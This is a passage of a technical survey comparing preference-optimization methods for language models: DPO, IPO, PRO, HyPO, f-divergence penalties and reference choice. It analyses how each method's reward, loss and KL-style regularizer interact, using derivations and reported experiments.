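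An offset also changes what the logistic loss estimates. With unlimited labels and an 80 percent preference, the ordinary loss is minimized at βm = 1.39. With γ = 1, the minimum moves to about 2.15, which corresponds to a 90 percent preference. If the labels are unanimous, the optimal margin is still infinite. Adding an offset to DPO's loss therefore exaggerates preferences and doesn't supply the finite target that protects IPO.

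Mohri and Zhong interpret IPO as a squared loss with an offset already built in, and they attribute its robustness to that offset. This interpretation fits pairs below the target. Above it the squared loss rises again, whereas their theorem on shifted losses requires a function that never rises. (They also print IPO's target as β/2. With that target a larger β would not bring the policy closer to the reference, as it does with Azar and colleagues' 1/(2β).)

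They also argue that losses with steeper penalties for misranked pairs give better guarantees when the network can produce only limited score gaps. To test this, they trained on HH-RLHF with an offset of 1, updating only a small set of added parameters. Final ranking accuracy was 71.6 percent with the logistic loss, 94.5 percent with IPO's squared loss and 99.7 percent with a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z)³. These accuracies probably measure fit to the training pairs, because InstructGPT's labelers agreed only about 73 percent of the time, and a model is unlikely to predict nearly every new label on a similar task. Fitting 99.7 percent of noisy labels may be the overfitting that IPO's designers wanted to avoid.

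Mohri and Zhong share the objection to giving every pair the same target. Forcing a fixed gap between two near-synonyms, they argue, teaches the model a difference that does not exist. Their method, SA-DPO (structure-aware DPO), makes the offset proportional to how different the responses are:

L_SA-DPO = −E[ log σ( βm − s d(y_w, y_l) ) ],

where s is a scale factor and d is a distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). Other options for d include edit distance, which counts changes to the text, and the gap between the scores of an existing reward model.

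Similar wording does not always indicate a weak preference. Two medical answers that differ only in recommending 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug have nearly identical embeddings, but the choice between them may be the clearest in the dataset. The difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers would handle this case better, but using it requires the separate network that DPO removed.

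The experiment on near-synonyms doesn't support the explanation either. On 100 synthetic pairs, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 with an implicit reward gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a gap of about 6.3. SA-DPO separated the near-synonyms more than DPO. Standard DPO has no offset to relax, and SA-DPO's loss can never be lower than DPO's for the same policy. The difference must therefore come from some other part of the training.

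The results on ordinary preference data are more favorable. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and split the test pairs by how different the two responses were. On the more distinct half, ranking accuracy was 76.6 percent with DPO, 78.0 percent with SimPO and 79.0 percent with SA-DPO. On the fifth of pairs they classed as most ambiguous, accuracy was 59, 65 and 70 percent, respectively. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an automated judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5 percent of the time. SimPO was the only baseline with a fixed offset, but it also differs from DPO in other ways, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain comes from adapting the offset to each pair.

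## The regularizer: how each method keeps the model near its reference

RLHF, DPO and IPO all start from the same KL penalty, but only RLHF computes it during training, using responses sampled from its policy. If the policy starts to produce often a response that the reference model rarely produces, that response appears in the samples and its large log-ratio increases the penalty. A batch of 512 responses will usually miss a response that the policy produces once in 10,000 tries, but such a response also adds little to the KL divergence.

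In DPO and IPO, the KL penalty appears only in the derivation of the loss. During training, the reference model enters only through the margins of the preference pairs, so how close the policy stays to it depends on the shape of the loss and on which pairs the dataset contains.

### The squared-margin penalty

To see how a loss on margins can act as a regularizer, Tang and colleagues expand the GPO loss around a margin of zero, where the policy equals the reference:

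E[ f(βm) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[m] + ½ f″(0) β² E[m²].

Since f′(0) is negative, minimizing the second term widens margins in favor of the preferred responses. The third term penalizes margins of either sign if f″(0) is positive. For DPO, the expansion is log 2 − (β/2) E[m] + (β²/8) E[m²]. For IPO, the expansion is exact because the loss is quadratic.

Near the reference, a smooth loss from the family therefore behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is 1 for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses, ½ for the logistic and Savage losses, and 0 for the hinge loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, so its β must be twice that of GPO's squared loss, or four times that of the original IPO loss, to keep the policy equally close to the reference. The factor of four also follows from the rewards, because the Bradley–Terry reward gap is about four times the win-rate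 gap when preferences are nearly even.

The expansion is less reliable far from the reference. When Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six losses, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the KL divergence lowest at large β. The exponential loss has the same factor of 1 but kept it no lower than the logistic loss did. The hinge loss fell between these two groups, although its factor is 0. A loss's behavior at large margins evidently matters more than its curvature at zero.

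For DPO, an exact version of the split shows what happens there:

log(1 + e^(−βm)) = −βm/2 + log( e^(βm/2) + e^(−βm/2) ).

The first term rewards a wide margin, and the second penalizes margins in both directions. The penalty grows like β²m²/8 for small margins, as in the expansion, but only like β|m|/2 for large ones. At large positive margins it rises slightly more slowly than the first term falls, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and a pair with unanimous labels has no finite best margin under DPO.

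### From squared margins to KL divergence

The squared-margin penalty has a close connection to KL divergence if the pairs come from the policy itself. Write u(y) for the log-ratio of y and g(y) for ∇ log π(y), the gradient of its log-probability. Since KL( π || π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y) u(y), its gradient is

∇KL = Σ_y u(y) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) g(y) = E[ u(y) g(y) ],

with the average taken over the policy's samples. The second sum vanishes because it is the gradient of Σ_y π(y), which is always 1.

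Now sample two responses y and y' independently from the policy, hold the samples fixed, and differentiate the penalty ½m² = ½( u(y) − u(y') )². The average gradient is

E[ (u(y) − u(y')) (g(y) − g(y')) ] = E[ u(y) g(y) ] + E[ u(y') g(y') ] − E[ u(y) g(y') ] − E[ u(y') g(y) ].

Each of the first two terms equals ∇KL. Because the samples are independent, each of the last two factors into E[u] E[g], which is zero. The total is 2∇KL. (Tang and colleagues' derivation contains a stray ½ and gives ∇KL, but a constant factor can be absorbed into the coefficient, so their conclusion survives.)

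The two-response example from the first section confirms the factor of two. The reference gives A and B equal probability, and the policy gives A 80 percent. If the policy's only parameter is its log-odds, the derivative of the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386, or 0.22. Two independent samples differ 32 percent of the time, and when they do, the margin between them is 1.386 in size, so the penalty's gradient is 0.32 × 1.386, or 0.44.

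With stored pairs, the same penalty averages over μ instead of the policy. This makes little difference at the start if μ resembles the reference, but the difference grows as the policy moves, because the responses it now favors may be rare or absent in the data. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which reducing the stored-pair penalty can fail to return the policy to the reference. The reference and μ are both mixtures of three bell curves, and the policy is the reference shifted by an adjustable amount c. Both the KL divergence and the penalty are zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has local minima far from there, where gradient descent can get stuck.

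They then measured both quantities while training a 700-million-parameter language model to summarize text, using the squared loss. In the range where the two rose together, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both grew about 100-fold, so Tang and colleagues' description of the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic is true only of the absolute change.

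The penalty was a tenth of the KL divergence. It would have been about twice the KL divergence if the pairs had been independent samples from the policy, with roughly normally distributed log-ratios. The policy had therefore probably moved much further on its own responses than on the stored ones. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and was a poor measure of the KL divergence, so the stored pairs were least reliable as a check on drift when the policy was drifting most.

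### What margins leave free

A margin stays the same if both of its log-ratios change by the same amount. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) therefore objects that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from the reference.

Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the data compare only A with B. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Both policies raise the odds of A against B to 3 to 1, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.20 and 0.74. The second policy almost always produces C, which no rater has seen.

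IPO does not constrain the probability of a response that μ never produces. Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference is uniform over y1, y2 and y3, and μ produces only y1 and y2, each half the time.

The data don't determine the right probability for y3 either, since nobody has compared it with anything. RLHF with the same win-rate reward would still need a reward model to estimate y3's win rate, but a bad estimate would have a limited effect. If raters always prefer y1 to y2 and β = 1, the optimal policy produces y3 33 percent of the time when the estimate is 0.5. The lowest and highest possible estimates, 0 and 1, give 23 and 44 percent.

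Azar and colleagues also report an experiment in which a third response is missing from the data and IPO stays closer to the reference than DPO. The dataset printed in the paper has one label preferring y_a to y_b and one preferring y_b to y_a. On those labels, both losses reach their minimum whenever the ratio of y_a's probability to y_b's is the same as in the reference, whatever the probability of the missing response. The reported difference must therefore come from the training procedure or from a different dataset.

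### When both responses lose probability

Developers often find that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. This cannot happen to a single pair if each response has its own adjustable logit. A DPO step then raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred response more likely. In a language model, responses share parameters, so a change that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of a similar preferred one. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two, so it doesn't penalize the drop itself. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

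A fall in both probabilities isn't necessarily a fault. Under the exact KL-regularized optimum, a response becomes less likely than under the reference whenever its reward is below β log Z. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, log Z is 2.07, so the optimal policy makes the third response more likely and the first two less likely, even though raters prefer the second to the first.

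*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how DPO can shift probability to such a third response even when it is absent from the data. The paper's example represents three responses by pairs of features: (1, 0) for y1, (½, ½) for y2 and (0, 1) for y3. Suppose the policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of the features, the reference is uniform, and the data contain only comparisons in which y2 is preferred to y1. Training lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. When the weights reach −1 and 1, the probabilities of y1 and y2 have fallen from 1/3 each to 0.09 and 0.24, while that of y3, which is not in the data, has risen from 1/3 to 0.67.

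If quality follows the features, y3 is the best response and DPO has generalized correctly. But the loss is just as low if y3 is gibberish that happens to lie in the same direction. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability, and we can't tell this from the margins on stored pairs.

### PRO and the missing part of the regularizer

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the exact split above. Averaged over independent pairs from μ, with the true preference probabilities in place of labels, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

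−β E[ s(y) log π(y) ] + ½ E[ log( e^(βm/2) + e^(−βm/2) ) ],

where s(y) is the win rate of y minus one half. (They write the second term as a KL divergence between a fair coin and one with bias σ(βm), which differs only by a constant.) All the information about preferences is in the first term, which acts on each response separately. The second term doesn't involve labels, so training could evaluate it on any responses at all.

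Standard DPO evaluates the penalty only on the labeled pairs, so a shared shift in their probabilities is not penalized. If μ covers every response and training uses the full term, the penalty is smallest only when the policy equals the reference. Guo and colleagues prove that any optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of every unlabeled response by the same constant C. It multiplies the probabilities of labeled responses by more than C if their score is positive and by less than C if it is negative.

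Computing the full regularization term would require a sum over all possible responses. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) instead groups the unlabeled responses into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled ones. This needs no sampling and no log-probabilities beyond those that DPO already computes. For pairwise labels, the loss is DPO's with added pseudo-labels that mark each labeled response as tied with the hyper response.

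With one pair and one label, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both the policy and the reference, because any particular long response has a minute probability. Its log-ratio is therefore almost zero, and the ties pull the log-ratio of each labeled response toward zero. If half the regularizer's weight falls on the labeled responses, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are about 0.53 and −0.53. At β = 0.1, that makes the preferred response about 200 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one about 1/200 as likely. DPO's loss on the same label keeps falling as the margin between the two rewards grows, and it doesn't determine the value of either reward.

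PRO therefore anchors the labeled responses but constrains the unlabeled ones much less. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing the hyper response's total probability stops any unlabeled response from growing indefinitely, and that most start out too unlikely to matter. But when that total is almost 1, a single unlabeled response could go from 10^−50 to near certainty without changing the loss, and the KL divergence could become large.

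The anchor still helped in the PRO experiments. When Pythia 6.9B was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data at β = 0.1, responses became much longer and the win rate fell during training with DPO, while both stayed near their first measured values with PRO. Mistral 7B, trained on UltraFeedback with β tuned for each method, scored 29.0 percent on the instruction-following test IFEval using PRO with pairwise labels, compared with 19.2 percent using DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 20.2 percent with PRO and 18.4 percent with DPO.

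PRO also gives the regularizer its own coefficient, α, whereas DPO's β scales the preference term and the penalty together. The separate coefficient helped when Guo and colleagues labeled single responses as desired or undesired and then discarded 99 percent of the desired ones. With the β that had worked best on the full data, the model produced meaningless repeated tokens and won only 5.6 percent of comparisons. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not fix this, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2 percent.

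### Coverage

Song and colleagues ask when a policy that fits the data well is also good by the KL-regularized objective. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference and that the learned reward has an average squared error of at most ε on those responses. The answer depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. Global coverage requires that no policy can make any response more than some factor C times as likely as the reference does. Equivalently, the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.

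Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose the reference gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y3, and the true rewards of y1 and y2 are equal. The optimal policy is then the reference. A policy that gives y1 and y2 49.5 percent each and y3 1 percent has implicit rewards that are off by only 0.01β on every response in the data. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, since it sometimes produces y3. Song and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure is possible with IPO, even if the policy minimizes the IPO loss exactly.

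An infinite divergence can't occur in practice, because a language model with a softmax output gives every response some probability. If the reference gave y3 a probability of 10^−200, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 4.5. The guarantee for DPO would still be useless, because its bound on the shortfall from the optimum is proportional to C√ε, and C would be at least 10^200.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues replace C with the largest factor among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The step that makes this possible is short. Suppose the learned reward always lies between −R and R. The exact RLHF policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference, which pays no penalty, so

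β KL( π || π_ref ) ≤ E_π[ r(y) ] − E_ref[ r(y) ] ≤ 2R.

The KL divergence is therefore at most 2R/β, no matter how wrong the reward model is outside the data. In DPO, the implicit reward of an unseen response can be arbitrarily large, so this limit does not apply.

The theorem depends on the reward being bounded. If a reward model could assign y3 an infinite score, RLHF would fail as DPO does. Song and colleagues respond that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. The bound on divergence can also be loose. With R = 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it allows a divergence of 100, and policies that far from the reference can still make some responses vastly more likely. The theorem shows that RLHF has a safeguard DPO lacks, but not that the safeguard is tight enough to matter for a given model.

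### HyPO

Song and colleagues propose a repair based on this analysis, called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds λ times the KL divergence, estimated on responses that the policy samples during training. The added gradient is the average of u(y)g(y) derived above. HyPO needs no reward model, value function or new labels, because computing a log-ratio requires only the policy and the reference.

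They compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of Pythia and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | KL divergence to the reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did over five passes through the data. Its win rates were still below those that earlier work reported for PPO with the same setup. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only the last four layers trainable, DPO lowered the average score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

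HyPO regularizes through both β and λ, so its lower divergence may partly reflect a stronger penalty. A larger β in DPO would also have reduced divergence. The higher win rates are better evidence that the policy's own samples provide something that stored pairs do not. But those samples have to be generated, and Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as training on it.

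### Replacing the KL divergence

Another approach is to change the distance measure. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y). It is the average of F(t) over samples from the reference, where F is convex and F(1) = 0. We write F for this function because f already denotes the loss. Choosing F(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence used so far.

The optimal policy again comes from a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, r(y) − βF′(t) has the same value λ for every response, so

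π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (F′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL divergence, the inverse of F′ is an exponential, and the formula reduces to the π* of the first section. Since λ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, the derivation of DPO still works, with βF′(t) as the implicit reward in place of β log t. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give conditions for the formula: the reference must give every response a positive probability, and F′ must be invertible and undefined at t = 0.

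F determines how much reward it takes to change a response's probability. The table gives the reward difference, in units of β, that would make it optimal to change one response's probability by a factor of t and leave another's unchanged.

| Divergence | F(t) | t = 0.001 | t = 10 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | −6.9 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Forward KL | −log t | −999 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log t − (t + 1) log( (t + 1)/2 ) | −6.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
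| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | −2.0 | 18 | 1,998 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | t log t + (t − 1)² | −8.9 | 20.3 | 2,005 |

Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, heavily penalizes abandoning a response that the reference produces, but only lightly penalizes favoring a new one. The chi-squared penalty does the opposite. Suppose a reward model overrates a bad response by 7β relative to a response whose probability stays the same. Under KL regularization, the optimal policy makes the bad response about 1,100 times as likely as it was under the reference. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this factor to about 3.8.

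There is also a statistical reason to prefer chi-squared. If a reward model's error on response y is e(y), then for data drawn from μ,

E_π[ |e(y)| ] ≤ √( Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y) ) · √( E_μ[ e(y)² ] ).

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum under the first root equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between π and μ, so limiting that divergence limits how far errors on the data can grow when the policy moves. A small KL divergence gives no such bound, because a policy can occasionally produce a response that is extremely rare in the data without increasing the KL divergence much.

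The same strictness can block improvements. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, it needs a reward advantage on the order of a million β to become a common answer. Language models spread their probability over so many responses that almost any individual good answer is at least that rare.

χPO is a DPO variant with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues proved an error bound for it that depends on how well the data cover the one policy χPO is compared with, while the corresponding bound for DPO depends on coverage of every policy, as described in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). But χPO's guarantee assumes that the responses came from the reference model. In UltraFeedback they came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4, so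 a policy can be close to its reference in chi-squared terms and still far from the data.

Wu and colleagues analyze online RLHF, where new comparisons arrive during training, and propose two algorithms. The first adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain responses, and they prove that its total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. The second samples more often where the optimal policy is sensitive to errors in the reward, and they prove that the shortfall of its learned policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Both results hold for any divergence that meets their conditions, which exclude the pure chi-squared penalty, whose F′ is defined at zero, and total variation distance, whose F′ takes only two values.

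The constants in these bounds depend on how much a small error in the reward changes the logarithm of a response's probability. With the error measured in units of β, the logarithm changes at a rate of 1 for KL, 1/(1 + 2t) for chi-squared plus KL, and t for forward KL. So the mixed penalty has tighter bounds than KL, and forward KL has looser ones. However, each policy's shortfall is measured against the best policy under its own divergence, so a smaller shortfall doesn't mean that users get better responses. The mixed penalty also did better in Wu and colleagues' simulations, but those used linear rewards and ten possible actions, not a language model.

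### Choosing the reference

Every penalty discussed so far inherits the reference's faults. A policy can meet IPO's target margin and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference strongly favored the rejected response. Chen and colleagues point out that ranking every pair in a dataset correctly would require a target large enough for the worst pair. If the reference prefers the rejected response in that pair by a factor of 1,000, β must be below about 0.072. If the factor is e^50, which a difference in length alone can produce, β must be below 0.01, and the target margin exceeds 50 for every pair.

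A better reference avoids this trade-off. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses when the original model is unavailable, which makes those responses more likely before preference training begins. But this weights the reference toward only the preferred half of the responses drawn from μ. Song and colleagues object to an earlier explanation of DPO's falling probabilities because it assumed that the reference's responses are distributed like the preferred ones.

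Developers can also move the reference during training. Suppose they reset it to the tuned policy after each of k rounds and keep the same reward and β. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so the final policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( k r(y)/β ). This is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 can move the policy as far from the original reference as one round at β = 0.1, even though the policy stays close to its current reference in each round.

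With several references, the simplest option is a weighted sum of KL penalties. If the weights w_i add up to 1, then

Σ_i w_i KL( π || π_i ) = E[ log( π(y) / Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i) ) ],

so the references act like a single one proportional to their weighted geometric mean. Two references that give a response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 count, with equal weights and before rescaling, as one that gives it 0.01. A response that either reference rules out stays ruled out.

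Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), combines tuned policies instead, and more cautiously. It splits the preference data into L parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each, all with the same reference. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, after a correction for differences in scale. An unseen response that one policy favors therefore gains little unless the others favor it too. This gives PEPO a guarantee like χPO's, but the responses don't have to come from the reference, and their distribution doesn't have to be known.

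The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate case, and the number of policies it requires grows with the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires more than 7,500 policies. The experiments used two or three for the smaller models, and approximated the minimum token by token. Even so, after training on UltraFeedback, PEPO's responses beat those of the initial model 76.1 percent of the time for Llama and 87.2 percent for Mistral, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for χPO. These results support combining several policies, but the experiments differed too much from the theorem's conditions to confirm its explanation. PEPO also produces a rule for sampling from several networks rather than a single network, so its output is awkward to use as the reference for another round of training.

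## How far the three choices are independent

Reward, regularizer and loss are independent choices only if developers can change one without changing the other two. They usually can when they train a separate reward model. Direct methods such as DPO and IPO train the policy on the preference labels themselves and combine all three choices in one formula, so changing one often changes another.

### Changing only the reward

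A developer can keep RLHF's reinforcement learning and KL penalty but replace the Bradley–Terry score with the win rate. Azar and colleagues describe this as the standard way to optimize IPO's objective, but they looked for a direct loss because reinforcement learning and reward estimation can both be resource-intensive.

Part of the work is estimating a win rate for every response the policy samples. A developer could train a preference model, like the one in online IPO, and average its predictions over opponents drawn from μ. With eight opponents per response, a batch of 512 responses needs 4,096 comparisons. One opponent per response is enough in principle, because the estimate is right on average, but the extra noise slows training. Even a single yes-or-no verdict from a judge gives a win-rate estimate that is right on average. The log-odds reward can't be estimated this way, because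 the log-odds of a single verdict are infinite.

The win rate is also bounded between 0 and 1, so developers can clip its estimates to that range without excluding any true value. The exact policy then has a KL divergence of at most 1/β from the reference, however wrong the preference model is, by the same argument that bounds RLHF's divergence for any bounded reward.

Developers can train the preference model with a logistic loss, so this system combines IPO's reward with DPO's loss.

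### Changing only the loss

Suppose the developer keeps RLHF's reward model, which scores one response at a time, but fits it with the squared loss ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − ½ )². If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the fitted score is the win rate plus a constant, so the policy step leads to IPO's optimal policy.

The match is a case of a theorem that Tang and colleagues prove for all GPO losses. Azar and colleagues' argument for the logistic loss shows why the theorem holds for any f. Each reward r has an optimal policy π_r, and for every pair of responses, the gap in r equals β times the margin of π_r. The reward model's loss at r therefore equals the direct loss at π_r. Every policy with the same possible responses as the reference is optimal for some reward, so optimizing the reward with the lowest loss gives the policy with the lowest direct loss.

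Replacing the logistic loss with this squared loss has therefore changed the reward too. But a squared loss doesn't always do that. The Savage loss from the section on losses can be written as

1 / (1 + e^z)² = ( 1 − σ(z) )²,

which is the squared error between the predicted probability and the label. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, it recovers the same scores as the logistic loss. What determines the reward is whether training fits the label with a probability or with the score gap itself.

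| | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | RLHF, DPO | Squared error on predicted probabilities (Savage) |
| Win rate | Preference model averaged over opponents, then reinforcement learning | IPO, or a reward model fitted by squared error on score gaps |

All four combinations are possible with a separate model. Among the GPO losses, the logistic loss always leads to the Bradley–Terry score, so a direct method that uses a GPO loss cannot fill the lower left cell.

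Direct methods can also change the loss without changing the target. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) proposes a family of losses called BPO, indexed by a function h, and proves that every member has the same optimal policy as DPO.

### Changing only the regularizer

RLHF applies the divergence at the policy step. Wu and colleagues' first algorithm fits its reward by maximum likelihood, using a formula that does not contain the divergence, and then computes the optimal policy. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore fit one reward model and try several divergences with it. Online training weakens this separation because the policy, which depends on the divergence, generates the next responses to compare.

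A direct method has to change its loss. With βF′(t) as the implicit reward, the DPO loss becomes

−E[ log σ( βF′(t_w) − βF′(t_l) ) ],

where t_w and t_l are the policy-to-reference ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The method is called f-DPO. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which introduced it, points out that the familiar cancellation of log Z(x) is special to the KL divergence.

For other divergences, the multiplier λ that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels instead. The policy problem also has multipliers that keep probabilities from going negative, and these depend on the response, so they need not cancel. They vanish if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, which is why f-DPO requires F′ to be undefined at zero. The pure chi-squared penalty fails this condition. Under it, the optimal policy can give two bad responses zero probability, and both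 then have an implicit reward of −2β even if one is much worse than the other.

The table below shows how much the results depend on the formula. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β = 1. The middle column gives the optimal probability of A when the reward gap is log 4. The last column gives the preference for A predicted by the implicit rewards of a policy that produces A 80 percent of the time.

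| Divergence | Policy's probability of A, for a reward gap of log 4 | Predicted preference for A, for a policy with A at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The same policy thus implies four different rewards. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, the KL formula leaves that policy unchanged, while the Jensen–Shannon formula keeps raising A's probability and the last formula lowers it.

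### What a change carries with it

| Change | With a separate reward model | In a direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score to win rate | Train a preference model, or refit the reward model with a squared loss | Replace the loss |
| Logistic loss to squared loss on score gaps | The reward changes, and developers can rescale it before the policy step | The reward and the strength of regularization change together |
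| KL to another divergence | Keep the reward model and repeat the policy step | Replace the implicit reward in the loss and retrain |
| One β to another | Keep the reward model and repeat the policy step | Retrain, with gradients of a different size |

The second row reflects the link between a direct loss's curvature and how strongly it regularizes. Because of this link, DPO needs about four times IPO's β. Fitting a reward model with the squared loss shrinks the reward gaps in the same way, but the developer can see the scores and multiply them by four before reinforcement learning starts.

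### The two jobs of β in DPO

In the derivation of DPO, β is the KL coefficient. In the finished loss, log(1 + e^(−βm)), it also multiplies m, so it affects how sharply the loss bends and how large its gradients are. RLHF separates these two roles because it fits the reward model before β has to be chosen.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the overlap explicit by adding a noise scale s to the Bradley–Terry model:

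p(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( [ r(y_w) − r(y_l) ] / s ).

Suppose a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(Δr/s), where σ is the logistic function, Δr is the reward gap between the two responses, and a larger s means noisier raters. Let κ be the KL coefficient, and let m be the difference between the two responses in log(π/π_ref), the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, Δr equals κm, so the probability is σ(κm/s). The β in DPO's loss is therefore κ/s, and the labels cannot determine κ and s separately.

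Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by log 16 and κ = 1, so the ideal margin is 2.77. If s = 1, then 94 percent of raters choose A, and DPO reaches the ideal margin at β = 1. If s = 2, then only 80 percent choose A, and DPO reaches half the ideal margin at β = 1 and needs β = 0.5 to reach the same policy as before. A developer who knows only that 80 percent of raters chose A can't tell whether the raters were noisy or the responses were close in quality. The usual convention s = 1 removes this ambiguity by defining the unit of reward.

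At the start of training, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even though it also moves the optimum further away.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, using SGD with a fixed learning rate and values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 percent. The table gives some of the results. Each was measured at the run's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, computed with β = 1 for every run.

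| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Above 0.0025, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, as the KL interpretation predicts. Below it, the relation reverses. Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that training on a pair stalls once the gradient βσ(−βm) falls below some threshold δ. Solving for the margin gives

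m = (1/β) log( β/δ − 1 ).

This margin is largest when β is about 4.6δ. If β is below 2δ, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the gradient is under the threshold from the first step.

The formula describes the shape of the curve better than its details. The observed peak implies a δ of about 0.0006, so the dead zone should extend to β = 0.0012. Yet the run at 0.001 reached a KL divergence of 0.35, more than the 0.29 of the run at 0.02, so training in this zone is slow but does not stop. The predicted peak margin is about 460, three times the observed mean, although Kruzhilov cautions that the formula gives a ceiling for one pair, not an average. The threshold depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a longer run would probably move the peak to a smaller β.

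Most developers will not see this effect, because they train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a factor of β in every gradient cancels. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's denominator dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this constant halves the updates when β is about 10^−5 for one model and just under 10^−6 for another. DPO runs normally use a β between 0.01 and 0.2.

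A related problem affects every optimizer, because the DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin m. Halving β and doubling the margin leaves the loss unchanged. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six passes over the data, their validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but their KL divergences per token were 0.81 and 0.28, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. The losses are not always this close. On HH-RLHF, those of a similar pair of runs differed by up to 0.03. Still, a developer who chooses β by the lowest validation loss may be comparing numbers that have little relation to how the policies behave.

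Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide by β:

(1/β) log( (1 + e^(−βm)) / 2 ).

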